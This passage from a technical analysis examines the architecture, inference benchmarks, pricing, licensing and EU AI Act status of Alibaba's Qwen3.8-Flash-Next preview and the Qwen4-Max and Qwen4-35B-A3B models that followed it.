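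Alibaba has also published a figure for the whole model. NVIDIA reports that Flash-Next achieved 8.6 times the prefill throughput of Qwen3.7-Plus at a context of 1 million tokens, with 90% of the prefix already in the cache. The software therefore processed only about 100,000 new tokens per request, each preceded by at least 900,000 others, which strongly favors sparse attention. If Qwen3.7-Plus has the same layout as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Flash-Next needs roughly 30 times less arithmetic per new token in this test, so the measured speedup is well below the theoretical one. On short prompts, where attention takes little work, the ratio of arithmetic per token would be close to the ratio of active parameters, about 2.8.

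The remaining figures come from hardware and software makers and from independent testers. NVIDIA reports more than 16,000 tokens per second per GPU and more than 200 per user on its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. It doesn't state the text length, the precision, or whether the first figure includes input tokens. LMSYS measured 540 tokens per second for a single request on four B200 GPUs, using a 4-bit version of the model and MTP.

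vLLM's tests on AMD's MI355X show how much the result depends on the setup. With 32 simultaneous requests, one GPU produced 1,282 tokens per second and eight GPUs sharing the model produced 1,831. A separate copy on each GPU would use the hardware much better if there were enough requests.

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark includes a more realistic workload that replays recorded sessions of AI agents. The benchmark replaces the original text with synthetic tokens. Acceptance rates measured on those tokens would be meaningless, so it fixes the accepted length at 3.24 tokens for three drafts. SemiAnalysis measured that value with thinking off. If thinking lowers it to 2.5, as on the DGX Sparks, decode with MTP would be about 23% slower than in the benchmark. Comparisons between chips also need care, because the H200 runs the FP8 version and newer Nvidia GPUs run a 4-bit one.

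### Early software problems

Both vLLM and SGLang supported the model at launch, but some setups needed fixes. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 on 2× NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10) with SGLang* (2026), a user's guide from the day after release, lists two temporary patches that the developers later built into the software. LMSYS traced a deadlock between two DGX Sparks to an older version of NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, and found that newer versions work. An early SGLang image couldn't load NVIDIA's 4-bit version of the model.

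Other problems have workarounds. Restarting on a single DGX Spark can take 55 minutes with an existing table file, but about ten if the user deletes the file first. Running out of memory can freeze the whole machine, so LMSYS recommends a separate program that stops the server before that happens. On four H100s, vLLM runs out of memory at startup unless it keeps the n-gram table in host memory, as it does by default.

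vLLM now recommends version 0.30.0 or later, and LMSYS recommend SGLang 0.5.22 or later.

### What the hosted version costs

At launch, Alibaba's hosted service cost $0.16 per million input tokens and $0.47 per million output tokens, almost the same as the prices Artificial Analysis listed later.

At the launch prices, an RTX PRO 6000 would have to be very busy to save much money. LMSYS tested the card with 64 simultaneous requests, each with 1,024 input tokens and 256 output tokens. A full day of work at that rate would cost about $83 on Alibaba's service. If one user sent the same kind of request nonstop, the day's work would cost only about $14 there. For most individuals, privacy or control is therefore a better reason to run the model locally.

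### Who may use the weights

The Qwen Community License 1.0, as reproduced on a Hugging Face discussion page, lets people use, modify, redistribute and sell the model without paying a fee, with two main restrictions on businesses.

A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name prominently. Companies that sell access to language models, or whose products are mainly AI assistants for coding or office work, need a separate licence from Qwen before any commercial use, whatever their size.

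A shop could therefore add a customer-service chatbot without permission, but a start-up would need permission to sell a coding assistant based on the model. The rule also covers affiliates, so the shop would need permission if its sister company sold such an assistant. Companies in these businesses may still use the model internally if they don't make it or its outputs available to others.

These terms are stricter than those of Qwen's other recent models. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, such businesses need a separate licence for the larger Qwen3.8-Max only if their annual revenue exceeds $50 million, and Qwen3.8-27B has the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

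Constantin reported at launch that the licence may not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act. The Act excuses developers of general-purpose models from some duties if they publish the weights and release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it. Alibaba has published the weights, but its licence requires some businesses to ask permission, which is hard to reconcile with the licensing condition.

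Without the exemption, Alibaba would have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits. Either way, Alibaba needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These duties fall mainly on Alibaba, not on people who only run the model.

The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. With 6 billion active parameters, Flash-Next would need about 280 trillion training tokens to reach that level, nearly eight times as many as Qwen3 used. It is almost certainly below the threshold, so its eligibility probably depends on the licence.

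## Did the Qwen4 models keep the design?

Qwen4-Max, the first full Qwen4 model, has all four components that the preview was meant to show: the GDN hybrid, QSA, GR and the n-gram embedding. Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first with open weights, has at least three of them. It is harder to tell how much the design improved the new models, because Qwen changed their training at the same time.

### The preview and its successors

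Alibaba offered a limited-time preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and launched the finished model five days later, according to *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026). The model runs only on Alibaba's services. Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on 4 December under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is much less restrictive than the preview's.

The table compares the three models. A dash marks a feature without a confirmed value.

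| Feature | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen4-Max | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, total / active | 125B / 6B | 2.4T / 71B | 35B / 3B |
| Token mixers | 3 GDN to 1 QSA | 3 GDN to 1 QSA | Linear and sparse attention, ratio – |
| Gated Residual branches | 4 | 4 | – |
| Position of the n-gram lookup | Layer 2 | Layer 2 | – |
| N-gram table | 51B | 328B | 20.5B |
| Routed experts, stored / used | 512 / 10 | – | 256 / 8 |
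| Shared experts | 1 | – | 1 |
| MTP module | 4B | Present, size – | About 2B |
| Context in tokens | 262,144 native, 1M extended | 1M | 1,048,576 native |

Most of the details of Qwen4-Max come from *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Qwen's launch post. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the same parameter counts and number of branches. The n-gram parameters are learned vectors, like the model's other weights, although Deutscher compares them to a cache of repeated calculations.

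According to 박, the launch post includes no detailed formulas. Qwen could therefore have changed finer points, such as QSA's block size or GR's per-channel gate, without changing anything in the table.

TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) and TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* repeat figures from Qwen's model card for Qwen4-35B-A3B. Qwen's download page lists a total of 57 billion parameters, which matches the sum of the backbone, the n-gram table and the MTP module.

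The clearest difference from the preview is the number of experts. Qwen4-35B-A3B has 256 per layer, half the preview's 512, and runs eight of them for each token, the same layout as the older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Qwen4 design therefore does not always use 512 experts.

The small model's native context also grew fourfold. The preview's MRCR score fell sharply on texts longer than the 256K tokens it was trained on. If Qwen trained the new model on longer texts, the drop may be smaller or start at a greater length. The 1M figure for Qwen4-Max is less informative, because the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash already offered the same length.

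The preview seems to have served its purpose for developers. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that the new model worked with llama.cpp and vLLM on release day, and that vLLM and SGLang had dedicated software images for it.

### How the n-gram tables scale

The three table sizes fit a simple pattern. In Flash-Next, each hash function has about 20 million rows, and the rows for one token together form a vector of 2,560 values. The table therefore has about 20 million × 2,560 = 51.2 billion parameters, regardless of how many hash functions the vector is divided among.

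The other two sizes fit if Qwen4-Max uses vectors of 8,192 values, like Qwen3.8-Max, and the small model uses 2,048, like Qwen3-Next:

| Model | Rows per hash function | Values in a token's vector | Product | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 10 million | 2,048 (assumed) | 20.5B | 20.5B |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 20 million | 2,560 | 51.2B | 51B |
| Qwen4-Max | 40 million | 8,192 (assumed) | 327.7B | 328B |

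Three round numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence, although other combinations would give the same products, such as 20 million rows and 16,384 values for Qwen4-Max. The round numbers would make the tables about 40, 80 and 160 times the size of the ordinary vocabulary, all within the range that Qwen tested before the preview.

File sizes support the figure for the small model. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* lists the model's 8-bit version at 62.3 GB with the n-gram table and 40.5 GB without it. The 21.8 GB difference corresponds to 20.5 billion parameters at 8.5 bits each, the usual average for this format.

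The tables hold 37% of the combined backbone and table parameters in Qwen4-35B-A3B, 29% in Flash-Next and 12% in Qwen4-Max, so Qwen evidently didn't give them a fixed share. Neither Qwen4 model uses the 25% share that gave the lowest loss in the earlier fixed-size experiment.

The small model's table can also stay outside fast memory. Unsloth stores it in a separate file, and the software can read individual rows from an SSD. A 3-bit version then needs about 18 GB of memory, while the smallest Flash-Next file that Willison ran was 72.5 GB.

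### Does the small model use 3 or 3.8 billion parameters?

Qwen's model card gives about 3 billion active parameters, while *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (oaoage and Faisal, 2026) gives 3.8 billion. The figures probably differ because only the larger one includes the two vocabulary matrices (the input embedding and the output head).

A rough reconstruction supports this. It assumes 40 layers, vectors of 2,048 values, and experts a quarter of that width, as in Qwen's earlier flagships. Its mixers have the same heads as those in Qwen3-Next, and its other parts follow Flash-Next.

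| Part | Stored | Counted as active |
|---|---|---|
| Routed and shared experts | 32.34B | 1.13B |
| 30 GDN layers | 1.01B | 1.01B |
| 10 attention layers, with indexer | 0.29B | 0.29B |
| Residual gates | 0.34B | 0.34B |
| Routers and n-gram projections | 0.04B | 0.04B |
| Total without vocabulary matrices | 34.0B | 2.8B |
| Input embedding and output head | 1.02B | 1.02B |
| Total | 35.0B | 3.8B |

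Both totals match the published ones, but the dimensions are guesses, and others could give similar totals. Without the residual gates, the larger active count would be 3.5 billion, so the published 3.8 billion is a hint that the small model has them too.

About 3.3 billion parameters, between the two figures, is the best estimate for the arithmetic per generated token, because the output head runs in full but the input embedding supplies only one row. The preview's headline figure of 6 billion also seems to leave out both matrices, so counted the same way, the new model uses about half as many parameters per token.

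### A comparison at 2.4 trillion parameters

Comparing Qwen4-Max with Qwen3.8-Max is the closest thing to a large-scale test of the design. Both have backbones of 2.4 trillion parameters, but Qwen3.8-Max, whose open version is Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, uses the Qwen3.5 architecture (vLLM, 2026). It has full attention instead of QSA, a single residual stream and no n-gram table.

The comparison of base models is the most useful because these models had not yet been post-trained. Qwen measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to predict each byte of text, on its own evaluation sets for knowledge, code, question answering, and science and mathematics. According to 박, Qwen4-Max was 5–13% better than its predecessor in all four areas while using 25% fewer active parameters. On knowledge, bits per byte fell 13.2%, from 0.560 to 0.486.

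The large gain on knowledge fits outside researchers' finding that the preview's n-gram table mostly helped with specific facts. But better data or more of it could have the same effect, and Qwen hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained Qwen4-Max on. Its published loss curve shows training progress only as a percentage.

Some of the improvement probably came from the data or the training recipe. In the preview's full-size comparison on identical data, the complete design lowered the loss by 0.058. Losses in Qwen's smaller test models were mostly between 1.5 and 1.8, so this is a drop of roughly 3–4%. Bits per byte is proportional to loss on the same text, so this drop can be roughly compared with the 5–13% gains. Those gains are larger, although Qwen measured them on different texts and at a much larger scale.

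The active parameter count also fell, from 95 billion to 71 billion, but none of the preview's new parts would reduce it. QSA keeps the attention matrices and adds an indexer, while GR and the n-gram layer add more weights. In a model with Qwen3.8-Max's dimensions, gates like the preview's would add about 12 billion active parameters. So Qwen must have made other changes, perhaps using fewer active experts or smaller token mixers. The lower parameter count makes the lower bits per byte more impressive, but the other changes make the improvement harder to credit to the four components.

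The evidence on stability is more direct. 박 reports that Qwen4-Max had no loss spikes throughout pretraining, and that Qwen mainly credits the architecture and improved optimization. The preview's run also had none, with a backbone a nineteenth as large. This suggests the small-scale stress tests were a good guide to training at full size. The two runs don't show which change was responsible, or whether the older structure would have had spikes in the Qwen4-Max run.

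### Tokens, prices and cost per task

Alibaba's main claim was that Qwen4-Max did better work for less money. The company tested this on Work360, its own benchmark of professional tasks. Artificial Analysis also ran both models on its own tests. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026) reports the results. The table combines these results with the prices in *Qwen4 Max API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and the price cuts that 박 describes.

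| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work360 score | 47.74 | 52.69 | +4.95 |
| Work360 cost per task | $4.43 | $1.67 | −62% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 34 | 43 | +9 |
| Artificial Analysis cost per task | $10.02 | $3.27 | −67% |
| Output tokens per task, Artificial Analysis | 171,000 | 105,000 | −39% |
| Price per million input tokens | $2.00 | $1.50 | −25% |
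| Price per million cached input tokens | About $0.25 | $0.075 | −70% |
| Price per million output tokens | $6.00 | $4.50 | −25% |

Qwen4-Max matched its predecessor's performance on Work360 with 24% fewer tokens at the highest reasoning setting and 35% fewer at the next one. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it used about 48% and 49% fewer tokens at those settings.

These token savings explain roughly 40–55% of the fall in cost on Work360. At the old prices and with the same mixture of tokens, they would have reduced the cost from $4.43 to between $2.88 and $3.37. Price cuts account for the rest of the fall, to $1.67. The reported saving in yuan was slightly smaller, at 58%, perhaps because Alibaba has separate prices in China.

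Price could explain even more of the drop in Artificial Analysis's figures. Output tokens cost only about $1.03 per task with Qwen3.8-Max and $0.47 with Qwen4-Max. Nearly all the rest should be input, whose cost fell from about $9.00 to $2.80, or 69%. If almost all of this input was cached, the 70% cut in the cached-input price could explain the entire drop, but if none of it was, Qwen4-Max must have used 59% fewer input tokens. The actual cached share is somewhere in between and can't be worked out from the published totals.

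A lower price is also weak evidence of a more efficient architecture. Qwen4-Max does need less arithmetic per token, but Alibaba can cut prices just to attract customers. Using fewer tokens to finish a task doesn't necessarily reflect the architecture either, since it depends largely on how a model is post-trained to reason and use tools.

Qwen3.8-Max improved with more training and no new architecture. 钛媒体's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max* reports that further post-training on coding and office work raised its Code Arena rating for web development by 22 points in September, to 1,691. Qwen4-Max later scored 1,750 on the same site, according to 一水. By the usual Elo formula, users would prefer Qwen4-Max's work to the September version's about 58% of the time. Ratings can drift as new models arrive, so the two gains are only roughly comparable.

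Qwen4-Max's nine-point gain on the Artificial Analysis index is a clear improvement in any case. Its predecessor had probably already had this extra training, because its figures nearly match the 34 points and $10.03 per task that Artificial Analysis lists for the September version. Qwen4-Max still scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Alibaba's launch post showed similar results, with Qwen4-Max first on four of 16 benchmarks.

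### Does the 35B model match the preview?

Alibaba's own benchmarks only partly support the claim that Qwen4-35B-A3B matches Flash-Next. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that it won six of 12 tests, including DeepSWE, which covers software engineering, and AutomationBench-AA, which covers work in business software. According to oaoage's summary, Hugging Face's launch post, *Welcome Qwen 4* by merve and Yakefu (2026), describes the new model as level with Flash-Next or partly ahead.

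This is still a strong result for the model's size. The new model has 28% of the preview's backbone parameters, or 32% of its total parameters counting the n-gram tables and MTP modules. On DeepSWE it scored 61.8, compared with 58.7 for Flash-Next in August. 凤凰网科技's *性能越级千亿模型，阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) lists further wins in writing whole programs, medical reasoning and video understanding, although it calls the older model Qwen3.8-Flash, without "Next".

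Most of the named wins are on agent or professional tasks, where post-training matters a lot. None is on a test that mainly measures recall of little-known facts, which a larger model has more room to store. An even split across these 12 tests therefore doesn't show that the two models are equal in general.

Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-35B-A3B a score of 25 at its highest reasoning setting, five points more than Qwen3.8-27B. Flash-Next's score of 40 isn't comparable because it comes from an earlier version of the index, 4.3. Qwen3.8-27B's score went from 52 in August to 20 in December. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists SciCode, AA-LCR and the original versions of CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests, but all four counted towards Flash-Next's score.

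The same change affects the earlier comparison between Flash-Next and Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen3.8-Max's score of 34 appeared beside Qwen4-Max's in November, so it probably comes from the newer index. Flash-Next's score of 40 is therefore not evidence that it outperformed Qwen3.8-Max.

智东西 also reports that the small model has the highest index score of any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. That would put it ahead of Flash-Next only if Artificial Analysis has tested Flash-Next on the newer index and counts it as a 125B model. Flash-Next has 176 billion parameters with the n-gram table included, which would put it outside the category.

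If the two models perform about equally well, the architecture can't be the main reason, because they largely share it. With the same training, the smaller model should do worse, since it has about half the active parameters and a backbone less than a third as large. Newer training is the most likely reason that it performs as well as it does. TechNode reports that Alibaba emphasized long knowledge-work tasks and coding with visual results, which fits the pattern of wins. Longer reasoning could also contribute, but the benchmark scores don't show how many tokens each model used.

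The lead over Qwen3.8-27B is more ambiguous. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored higher on 10 of the 12 benchmarks while using about a ninth as many parameters per token, but it differs from the dense model in both architecture and training. Newer training apparently made up for a large difference in size between two Qwen4-style models, so it could also account for much of this lead.
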